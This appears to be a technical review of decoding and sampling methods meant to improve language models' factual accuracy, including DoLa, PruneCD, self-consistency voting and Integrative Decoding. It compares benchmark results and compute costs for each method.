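Only the original LLaMA improved clearly on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR News. FACTOR News has 1,036 questions, so one standard error is a little over one percentage point, and the one-point changes in four of the other models could be chance. Pythia gained 15 points on TruthfulQA's MC2 score but lost three on FACTOR. The TruthfulQA gain depended on switching off the cut-off, which on FACTOR lowered Pythia's accuracy to 28%, barely better than guessing.

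Qwen 2 72B's MC2 fell from 63% to 46% with α = 0.5, the setting that gave the highest MC1. With the usual α = 0.1, MC2 was 60%, so most of the fall comes from the unusual setting. But even at the better setting for MC1, that score fell from 44% to 39%. An appendix gives Qwen 2 7B a baseline MC2 of 49% instead of 58%, which would turn its loss into a small gain. This is probably a copying error, because all three baseline scores there match those of one DoLa setting to four decimal places.

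The replication covers only multiple-choice tests. OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 models that graded TruthfulQA's written answers, and Da Silva and colleagues did not rerun that part of the benchmark. Their results therefore do not show whether DoLa improves the text a newer model writes.

### Why the contrast often changes nothing

DoLa can change which of two tokens ranks higher only if the early layer prefers one of them. Subtracting the score of token b from that of token a gives

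F(a) − F(b) = log( q_N(a) / q_N(b) ) − log( q_M(a) / q_M(b) )

The first term measures how much more likely one token is than the other at the last layer, and the second measures the same thing at the early layer. In the earlier example of Washington State's capital, layer 16 gave "Seattle" 55% and "Olympia" 10%, and subtracting the second term put "Olympia" first. If layer 16 had given both tokens the same tiny probability, the second term would have been zero and "Seattle" would have stayed first.

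Da Silva and colleagues traced the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions from layer to layer. In the models they examined, both probabilities stayed low through the early layers and then rose sharply, starting at the same layer. An early layer that hasn't yet raised either probability can't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer a second explanation in *PruneCD*, based on how flat the early predictions are. They measured entropy, which is low when a model favours a few tokens and high when it spreads its probability widely. Over 1,000 trivia questions on Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy was 1.37 for the full model, equivalent to about four equally likely tokens, and 11.75 for the early layers that DoLa selected. The maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the early predictions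 were almost uniform. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was also in the full model's top 25.

If the early layer's distribution is uniform, q_M is the same for every token, so DoLa's final softmax returns the last layer's own probabilities, except for tokens removed by the cut-off. This would explain why several models' scores barely changed in the replication. For Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, the best TruthfulQA setting had no cut-off, and MC2 with DoLa was within 0.05 percentage points of the baseline, probably because DoLa did almost nothing in that setting.

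DoLa's rule for choosing a layer adds to the problem, because the layer that differs most from the last one tends to be the least developed one available. The rule is supposed to adapt its choice to each token, but Yu and colleagues found that on Llama 3.1 8B it consistently chose layer 16 when given layers 16 to 31, and layer 0 when given layers 0 to 15.

None of this explains why the original LLaMA is different. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers, vocabulary sizes and other design features, and found no pattern. They suggest the amount of training text may matter. Among the models with public figures, the two that gained on MC2, LLaMA 7B and Pythia, had seen the least text, about 1 trillion and 0.3 trillion tokens. But OLMo already had the sudden late rise after 0.1 trillion tokens, so long training can't be the whole cause.

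### Written answers from newer models

Two later papers, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Yu and colleagues, partly fill the gap left by the replication by testing DoLa on TruthfulQA's written answers, with other language models as graders. Both groups were proposing rival methods, so they had no incentive to get the best results from DoLa.

| Tested by | Model | False answers, greedy → DoLa | Informative answers, greedy → DoLa |
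|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 11% → 21% | 42% → 66% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 15% → 28% | 45% → 74% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 27% → 43% | 51% → 89% |
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 22% → 22% | 76% → 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% → 53% | 67% → 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-4 9B | 36% → 41% | 87% → 82% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 42% → 34% | 65% → 78% |
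| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 46% → 39% | 52% → 68% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 47% → 46% | 80% → 83% |

DoLa made the answers more informative in eight of the nine cases. False answers rose in four cases, fell in four and stayed the same in one. For Mistral 7B v0.3, they fell by eight points in one paper's test and not at all in the other's. The two papers' baselines for that model are 20 points apart, so the prompts and graders probably matter more than DoLa does.

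Yu and colleagues prompted the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With DoLa, the three Llama models gave informative answers more often but also gave false ones more often, which suggests that they refused less. LLaMA-33B had changed in the same way in the original tests.

The repetition penalty may contribute to this change. With an almost uniform early layer, a token with a final probability of 60% has a raw score of about 11.3. Dividing that by the penalty of 1.2 lowers it to 9.4, below the 9.9 of an unpenalised token with a probability of 15%. If the penalty also applies to words in the prompt, as it does in common software, it would strongly discourage the model from repeating "I have no comment". Chuang and colleagues did not test this explanation on TruthfulQA, and varied the penalty only on reasoning problems.

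Both papers also report a combined score, the truthful share multiplied by the informative share. This score can be misleading because it can differ from the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. For example, if a model declines half the questions and answers the other half falsely, half its answers are truthful and half are informative. Its combined score would be 25%, even though none of its answers are both. The original TruthfulQA and DoLa papers counted the answers that were both, so their figures are not comparable with these combined scores.

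Short trivia questions are a clearer test of whether a model recalls more facts. Yu and colleagues used 11,313 questions from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into a search engine. The scores below are the percentages of answers that exactly match a reference answer. PruneCD is Yu and colleagues' own method.

| Model | TriviaQA: greedy | DoLa | PruneCD | Natural Questions: greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
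|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.3 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 35.5 |

DoLa changed these scores by less than 0.4 points, about as much as expected from chance. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly small effect on long answers. When they checked the individual claims in answers to 120 prompts from the LongFact benchmark, DoLa changed factual precision by between −0.7 and +0.5 points.

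### SLED and ActLCD

Zhang and colleagues tested DoLa, their own ActLCD, and SLED, which nudges the final logits in the direction they have been moving. Each range below shows the change from greedy decoding, in percentage points, across the same five models they tested on TruthfulQA.

| Method | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | Factual precision on LongFact | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
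| DoLa | −5.0 to +7.8 | −0.7 to +0.5 | −2.5 to +1.4 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| SLED | −2.2 to +0.7 | −0.5 to +0.9 | −0.4 to +0.9 | −1.4 to +0.8 |
| ActLCD | +4.7 to +13.5 | +0.2 to +2.2 | +0.4 to +7.5 | +0.5 to +7.2 |

Researchers outside the SLED team ran this test, but they have a competing method and had to adapt SLED's code to newer models. SLED had little effect on most scores, but on GLM-4 the share of informative answers fell by almost 20 points. SLED also reduced the number of true claims in long answers on all five models. On Llama 3.1 8B, true claims per answer fell from about 118 to 101 and precision fell by half a point, so the shorter answers were no more reliable.

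ActLCD is the only one of the three that improved truthfulness on every model. It applies DoLa's contrast only when a small trained network triggers it, and the training penalises a missed contrast five times as heavily as an unnecessary one. The network seems to matter, because when Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule that applied the contrast only when the model was confident, accuracy on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, fell below that of greedy decoding on four of the five models.

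ActLCD's gains are harder to interpret than DoLa's because ActLCD learns from examples in which GPT-4o marked the errors. Some of the improvement may come from those labels rather than from contrasting layers. Training the model itself on the same examples would be a useful comparison. The improvements in long answers were also small and sometimes came with fewer claims. On GLM-4, precision rose by 2.2 points while the number of true claims per answer fell from about 123 to 115. ActLCD's results come from its own developers.

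### Removing layers from the middle

PruneCD also contrasts a strong prediction with a weak one, but it gets the weak one by running the model a second time with a few layers removed, all the way to the output. To choose the layers, Yu and colleagues remove one at a time, measure how far the model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA falls, and pick those whose removal lowers it most. For Llama 3.1 8B, they remove between three and eight of the 32 layers.

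The resulting predictions are weaker but not uniform. Their average entropy was 2.27, and on average they shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model. The method nearly doubles the arithmetic because the second run uses most of the layers again, but processing both runs as one batch kept the delay on TruthfulQA to 1.06 times the baseline.

The largest reported gain is on TruthfulQA's written answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers rated truthful rose from 88.9% to 92.8%, and the share rated informative rose from 42.0% to 85.2%. But Yu and colleagues report that the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then briefly explained why it was uncertain. The graders rated such replies as both truthful and informative. These explanations may help the reader, but they don't correctly answer the question.

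The trivia scores in the table above are a better guide to recall, and PruneCD improved all eight by a small amount, between 0.5 and 1.1 points. These gains depend less on the scoring method than those on TruthfulQA, where the developers also used some of the questions to help select the layers. With one fixed setting for all tasks, the gains on the three Llama models shrank slightly, to between 0.2 and 0.8 points. PruneCD improved reasoning more, raising GSM8K accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 51.6% to 54.1% on Mistral 7B v0.3. The developers made all these measurements themselves.

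### Choosing the layer by attention

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) keeps DoLa's contrast between an early layer and the last one, and changes only how the early layer is selected. Its three methods use attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. One method picks the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the last layer's. Another picks the layer that spreads its attention most widely, and the third picks the layer that concentrates it most.

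On TruthfulQA, concentrated attention raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 to 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa and 40.4% for greedy decoding. The advantage over DoLa was much smaller on models from other families, with the best attention method scoring 58.2% to DoLa's 57.7% on Gemma 7B and 56.4% to DoLa's 56.3% on Mistral 7B. MC1 scores were usually no better than DoLa's.

Sakai and colleagues follow the original evaluation procedure, so the objection about answer length may apply to their results too. They report that DoLa raised Mistral 7B's MC2 from 48.0% to 56.3%, whereas Da Silva and colleagues found that it stayed at 48% with the corrected scoring. Results are more modest on FACTOR, where DoLa's developers say they kept the softmax. On FACTOR's Wikipedia questions, the best attention method scored 62.6% on LLaMA-7B and 64.1% on Gemma 7B, both less than one point above DoLa.

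## What do repeated sampling and voting gain on short factual questions?

Self-consistency samples several answers and takes a vote among them, without adjusting the model's token predictions as layer contrast does. A vote among 15 answers requires generating about 15 times as many tokens as the baseline. Voting brought large gains on arithmetic problems when researchers introduced it in 2022. On questions that only require recalling a fact, it adds few correct answers, and most of the errors it removes become refusals.

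### How self-consistency works

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) designed the method for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before its final answer. The model samples several responses instead of producing one greedy response. A program then extracts the final answer from each response, ignores the reasoning, and counts how often each answer appears.

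One example from Wang and colleagues is the question of whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city named Albany. Greedy decoding with Google's PaLM model gave the wrong answer, yes. Two sampled responses compared the city with Albany, New York, and gave the correct answer, no. One of them included supporting population figures that Wang and colleagues describe as not exactly correct. A vote can therefore return a correct answer whose supporting details are false.

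Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the response. On school maths, this gave 59.9% accuracy, or 74.1% when the probability was adjusted for the response's length. A plain count of votes gave 74.4%. In the main tests, the model sampled 40 responses per question. The results below are for the largest version of PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and both columns use chain-of-thought prompting.

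| Test | Type of question | One greedy answer | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| StrategyQA | Several reasoning steps over facts | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| BoolQ, closed-book | Yes or no | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| HotpotQA, closed-book | Several facts combined | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 39 extra answers per question raised accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K's maths problems and 4.9 points on HotpotQA's factual questions. Each point gained took about two extra answers per question on GSM8K and eight on HotpotQA.

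Wang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of samples, at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40. Accuracy kept rising up to 40, but in most cases the early samples brought most of the gain, and they advised users to start with 5 or 10. For UL2, the weakest of their four models, they give figures for two sets of maths problems:

| Method | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 23.6% | 10.7% |
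| One sampled answer | 19.7% | 9.5% |
| Vote among 5 | 24.9% | 11.3% |
| Vote among 10 | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Vote among 40 | 26.9% | 15.0% |

A single sampled answer was less accurate than a greedy one because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, so the first few votes partly made up for that loss. On AQuA, voting over five samples was 5.2 points more accurate than taking one sample, but only 1.3 points more accurate than greedy decoding. Comparing a vote with a single sample can therefore overstate the gain from voting for someone who would otherwise use greedy decoding.

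### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample independently has a probability p of being right. With an odd number of votes N, the majority is right with probability

P(N) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2

k is the number of correct votes, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N votes are correct. The table shows the formula's results for individual questions and for two mixed sets.

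| Chance that one sample is right | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 79% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Half the questions at 60%, half at 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half the questions at 85%, half at 40% | 62.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% | 60.6% |

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the first four extra votes each raise accuracy by about two percentage points, and the next ten each raise it by about one. If it answers correctly 40% of the time, accuracy falls because more votes make a wrong majority more likely. Across equal numbers of both kinds of question, the gains and losses cancel exactly.

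The last row rises and then falls. Three votes bring most of the gain on the easy questions, but accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling as votes are added. With unlimited votes, accuracy on this set would end at 50%. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same rise and fall in systems that vote over several model calls, with accuracy improving on easy questions and worsening on hard ones.

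Single-answer accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much voting will help. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, 15 votes raise its accuracy to 79%. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting leaves its accuracy at 60%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that asking each test question twice reveals much of the difference. In the first case, exactly one of the two answers is right on 48% of questions, while in the second this never happens. Two calls per question can give a developer a rough forecast before running 15, although they don't fully determine how accuracy changes with the number of votes.

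Real models show the same mixture of gains and losses. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples from each of two models for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points, while accuracy could fall only slightly on questions the model already usually got wrong. These questions test reasoning as well as knowledge, and both models are small by current standards.

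Most factual questions have far more than two possible answers, so a correct answer can win the vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the correct answer can win even if a model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are diverse. Suppose a model names the right scientist in 30% of its samples and splits the rest evenly among 14 others. Each wrong name then gets about 5% of the votes, and the right one usually wins. But if one wrong name gets 40%, that name usually wins. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) therefore points out that marking each response right or wrong generally isn't enough to calculate the accuracy of a vote, because a researcher also needs to know which responses agree with one another.

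Voting cannot correct an error that appears in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all repeat it. The vote on such a question is unanimous, which makes the wrong answer look reliable.

### Why recall gains less than arithmetic

As the number of votes grows, the result approaches the model's most likely final answer. In a maths problem, greedy decoding may miss that answer because it follows only one line of reasoning. Other lines of reasoning may lead to the correct result, and voting adds their probabilities together. When the model gives a short factual answer without reasoning, there are no separate lines of reasoning to combine. Greedy decoding usually returns something close to the most likely answer already, so a large vote mostly repeats it while using more compute.

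Tests of direct recall fit this explanation. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) told three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer without reasoning. They compared greedy decoding with a vote among 32 samples on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. Voting brought only marginal gains and required generating about 32 times as many tokens. *SSRL* (2025) also reports that increasing the number of votes brings only marginal improvement on average across six benchmarks.

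The models could often produce the right answer, but not often enough for it to win a vote. If the right name appears in 10% of samples and one wrong name in 50%, taking more samples makes the wrong name more likely to win. Yang and colleagues retrained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and excluded the facts in the test questions from the training data. Llama 3.1 8B's greedy accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Before retraining, the models could usually produce the newly correct answers at least once in 256 attempts.

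For other facts, the right answer never appears among the samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

A better selection method can help on the remaining questions. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge answers using the model's internal states, then used it to pick one answer from a large set of samples. Accuracy was 12% higher in relative terms than with greedy decoding, so a model at 20% would rise to about 22%. Unlike voting, this method needs labelled training data and access to the model's internal states.

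### Five models on SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric

The models in those recall tests were small or answered without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tested voting on five reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. They used 800 closed-book questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, and compared a single answer with a vote among 5, 10 or 15 answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and o3-mini ran at low reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens. The two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reasoned for as long as they normally would. All the models except GPT-5 mini were told to answer only when sure.

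Accuracy barely changed for most of the models. o3-mini's accuracy stayed the same even though the model generated more than 15 times as many reasoning tokens. GPT-5 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained about one point on SimpleQA with five votes, and more votes didn't help. Those two models and Qwen3-8B did not improve on FACTS Parametric. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, gaining about four points on SimpleQA with 15 votes. It also improved on FACTS Parametric, but stopped improving after ten votes.

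The hallucination ratio fell for every model. With 15 votes, it dropped by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Some questions that a model got wrong with a single answer were no longer wrong after a vote among 15. Zhao and colleagues counted how many of these became abstentions and how many became correct answers.

| Model | SimpleQA: now declined | SimpleQA: now correct | FACTS Parametric: now declined | FACTS Parametric: now correct |
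|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 73.9% | 26.1% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 20.4% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 43.9% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.7% | 3.3% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6% | 7.4% | 98.6% | 1.4% |

In nine of the ten cases, most of the removed errors became refusals. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric, most became correct answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may be because the questions are phrased like searches, and that Gemini may also know more of these facts.

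Voting may favour abstention, because every "I don't know" counts towards the same answer, while votes for guesses are split among different answers. If 15 samples contain five refusals and ten guesses at a date, with no date appearing more than three times, "I don't know" wins. The effect should be strongest in models that often decline anyway. Qwen3-8B, for example, declined 66.7% of SimpleQA questions when it gave a single response to each, and got 3.3% right and 30.0% wrong.

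The table also leaves out correct answers that were lost in the vote. If the 8-point fall for GPT-5 mini applies to SimpleQA, voting turned wrong answers into correct ones on at least 2.1% of questions (26.1% of 8 points). Accuracy rose by only about one point, so voting must also have lost correct answers on about 1% of questions.

More abstention can still be an improvement. With one answer per question, GPT-5 mini got 22.1% of SimpleQA right and 40.6% wrong, and declined 37.3%. On the same assumption, 15 votes would give about 23% correct, 33% wrong and 44% declined. The share of attempts that are correct would rise from 35% to about 41%. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, the score would rise from −0.19 to about −0.10 per question. The extra compute mainly helps users who want fewer false statements, because the share of all questions answered correctly barely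 changes.

### What each improvement costs

Voting over 15 sampled answers requires 14 more samples per question than the baseline, or 14,000 more over 1,000 questions. A four-point gain in accuracy adds 40 correct answers, so each additional correct answer requires 350 extra samples. The table applies the same calculation to the other approximate changes in accuracy that Zhao and colleagues report, assuming that every sample takes the same amount of compute.

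| Model | Votes | Change | Extra samples per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 15 | 4 points more correct | 350 per correct answer |
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 5 | 1 point more correct | 400 per correct answer |
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 15 | 1 point more correct | 1,400 per correct answer |
| o3-mini | 15 | No change in accuracy | No gain |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 8 points fewer wrong | 175 per error removed |
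| o3-mini | 15 | 5 points fewer wrong | 280 per error removed |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 15 | More than 15 points fewer wrong | Under 94 per error removed |

At low effort, GPT-5 mini wrote about 296 reasoning tokens per SimpleQA question. With five votes, each additional correct answer therefore took about 118,000 reasoning tokens. This estimate is rough because a one-point change on 800 questions is eight questions, which could be chance.

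The best number of votes depends on the goal. GPT-5 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B stopped gaining correct answers after five votes on SimpleQA, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped after ten on FACTS Parametric. o3-mini did as well with one answer as with 15. More votes can still reduce false answers by turning more of them into refusals. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a method that uses additional samples only for this purpose. It returns the model's greedy answer if at least half of the additional samples agree with it, and otherwise abstains.

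### Gemini 2.5 and newer models

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that voting has become wasteful because newer models answer reliably the first time. He tested voting with 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 samples, but used at most 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second model read the responses and picked the most consistent answer, which differs from a plain count of votes.

| Model | Test | Mainly tests | Samples | Change in accuracy | Token multiplier |
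|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | HotpotQA | Facts | 20 | +0.4 points | About 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | MATH-500 | Reasoning | 20 | Peaked near 10 samples, fell slightly after 15 | About 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MATH-500 | Reasoning | 15 | +1.6 points (98.0% to 99.6%) | About 15 |

Flash-Lite answered 250 questions, so the 0.4-point gain on HotpotQA is one more correct answer. That answer took 4,750 extra samples, and a difference of one question is too small to show whether voting helped. Loo attributes the slight decline on MATH-500 to wrong responses that the second model failed to filter out, but with so few questions, chance could also explain it.

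The HotpotQA result may be weak evidence about recall, because Loo doesn't state whether the model had access to the supporting documents. It probably did, since he describes its accuracy as close to the ceiling, while *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, working closed-book, correctly answered only 59.7% of a selection of HotpotQA questions. If Loo's model had the documents, his test measured how well it combines facts it is given.

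Voting over 15 samples cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on maths by four-fifths, from 2% to 0.4%, though accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. The first three samples were enough for 1.2 of those points, and the next twelve added only 0.4. A user for whom the remaining errors matter might reasonably pay for three answers.

Loo's explanation covers tasks where a model already answers almost everything correctly. Accuracy on SimpleQA is far lower, but voting also added few correct answers there, because many wrong answers recur across samples or the right one appears too rarely to win the vote. Voting works best between these extremes, on questions where the model is often right and its errors vary.

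Repeated errors also limit what voting gains with newer models on other tasks. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three Gemini runs scored 77.4% on questions about videos, while one ordinary call scored 78.5%. The runs often misread a scene in the same way, so voting didn't correct the mistake.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents, which again doesn't test recall. With fixed inputs, voting over three answers changed accuracy on 30 decisions by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times for every decision, so voting couldn't have changed its results.

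## How can several samples improve a long answer?

Ten sampled biographies of the same person will all differ, so there is no most common version to pick by vote. Each mixes true and false claims. If one contains 14 true claims and 6 false ones, choosing it keeps all 6 errors and loses any true claims that appear only in the other nine.

Individual claims recur across samples, however, and a claim that appears in many samples is more likely to be true than one that appears in only a few. The model can use this agreement to pick one response, merge the recurring claims, or write a new answer that draws on all the samples at every token.

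### Picking the most consistent response

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the samples into one prompt and ask the model which response agrees best with the rest. The method needs one call per sample and one more to choose. In the last call, the model writes only the number of the chosen response, so with eight samples it generates about eight times as many tokens as the baseline. But it also reads all eight responses in that call, which roughly doubles the total tokens processed.

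On TruthfulQA, universal self-consistency with eight samples raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7% for Google's PaLM 2-L, and from 79.8% to 82.5% for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. At least 99% of the chosen answers were informative, so the gains didn't come from refusals. A perfect selector would have reached 93.8% and 94.9% with the same samples, so universal self-consistency achieved only about 18% of the possible gain with each model.

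Chen and colleagues recommend about eight samples. TruthfulQA scores kept rising with more, but summaries of TV episodes stopped improving after five samples, and accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell with 16. They suggest that the model handles long prompts poorly and counts agreement imperfectly. Shuffling the responses hardly affected their results. But Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) found in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* that the model usually picked the first response in a long list, and always picking the first is no better than taking a single sample.

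*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) cuts each response to a fixed length, which keeps the prompt short but leaves out any claims near the end. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) avoids the long prompt by turning each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring agreement between the lists. The method's accuracy rose with the number of samples much as it does with ordinary voting, but the test used maths problems rather than factual claims.

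### Merging claims that recur

Thirukovalluru and colleagues sample 50 answers, split them into sentences and group sentences with similar meanings. They discard the small groups, take the longest sentence from each remaining group and have the language model combine these sentences into one answer. This requires 51 calls to the language model, 50 for the samples and one for merging. A much smaller model compares the sentences.

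The merging call can still take a long time. On four Nvidia A6000 GPUs, Llama 2 70B took about 24 hours per dataset to generate all the samples and about 15 hours to merge them. The samples for a question share a prompt, which probably made them faster to generate.

The results below are for ChatGPT. ASQA contains ambiguous questions, each with several short answers that a full response should include. QAMPARI asks for lists, so precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the response lists.

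| Method | ASQA: length | ASQA: short answers included | QAMPARI: precision | QAMPARI: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 56 | 37.1% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| Most consistent sample | 65 | 39.1% | 20.7% | 19.2% |
| Longest sample | 83 | 37.8% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Merging random groups | 85 | 42.6% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Merging the largest groups | 101 | 44.1% | 23.0% | 20.5% |

On ASQA, merging random groups produced about four-fifths of the gain, so most of the improvement came from combining material from many samples rather than from selecting the claims that recur. The ASQA score also doesn't penalize false claims, so it doesn't show whether the longer answers were more reliable. QAMPARI does penalize wrong items, and selection mattered there. Merging random groups nearly halved precision, while merging the largest groups raised both precision and recall.

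The method stopped improving much after about 20 samples, and its recall on QAMPARI reached only 20.5% with all 50, although the samples still contained unused facts. If it had kept every correct item that appeared in any sample, recall would have risen from 13.9% with one sample to 18.2% with two, and from 35.9% with 25 to 40.1% with 50. Both doublings add about 4.2 points, but the second takes 25 extra samples instead of one.

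Using a language model to compare the claims takes more calls. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) merges each response's claims into a growing list, one response at a time, so ten samples need nine merging calls. Merging can also introduce errors. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a procedure that should have produced only true claims gave texts that were 92.7% to 94.4% factual, but merging had caused the errors in only five of the 20 faulty texts the researchers examined.

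### How Integrative Decoding works

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, have the model write a new answer without listing or judging claims. The model samples several responses to a prompt. For each one, the method builds a new input containing the prompt, that response, an instruction to answer again, and the prompt once more. The model processes all these inputs in parallel, and the method combines their predictions to choose each token:

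next token = argmax over y of Σⱼ log p(y | prompt, response j, prompt, answer so far)

Integrative Decoding appends the chosen token to every input and repeats the process, so all the inputs produce the same answer. It adds predictions together, whereas contrastive decoding subtracts one from another.

In Cheng and colleagues' example, the model is writing a biography of Harry Potter and has reached "Born on". Two samples give his birthday as July 31, one gives May 28, and one gives only a year. The probabilities below are invented.

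| Sample in the input | July | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Year only | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| May 28 | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| July 31 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Sum of logarithms | −2.4 | −6.2 | −10.6 |

"July" has the highest sum and wins. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the result can differ from a majority vote, and one confident error can outweigh several correct samples. For example, if the input with "May 28" gave "July" only 0.1% and "May" 94.9%, "May" would win even though the other three inputs make "July" more likely.

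Like layer contrast, the method suits open-weight models, whereas picking or merging responses also works through an ordinary API.

### Counting and measuring the cost

With k samples, the model writes k responses and then runs k parallel streams to write the final answer. Counting each stream's tokens separately, it generates about 2k times as many tokens as the baseline. Each stream also processes an extra copy of the prompt and one full sampled response. The table assumes a 50-token prompt and 300-token answers, with the prompt processed only once during sampling.

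| Samples | Universal self-consistency: generated tokens | All tokens | Integrative Decoding: generated tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4× | 7× | 8× | 12× |
| 8 | 8× | 14× | 16× | 23× |
| 16 | 16× | 28× | 32× | 46× |

Cheng and colleagues timed Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA, using four samples, a batch size of 64 and one Nvidia A100. Integrative Decoding took 11.0 times as long per token of the final answer as greedy decoding, and universal self-consistency took 9.1 times as long. One of the reported units is probably wrong, because greedy decoding's 0.10 milliseconds per token doesn't match its throughput of 976 tokens per second, but the throughput figures give almost the same multiplier for Integrative Decoding, 11.2.

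Large batches already keep the processor busy, so the extra streams add a lot of delay. For a single user on idle hardware, the delay might be only a little over twice the baseline, because the samples can run in parallel and so can the streams. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure this case.

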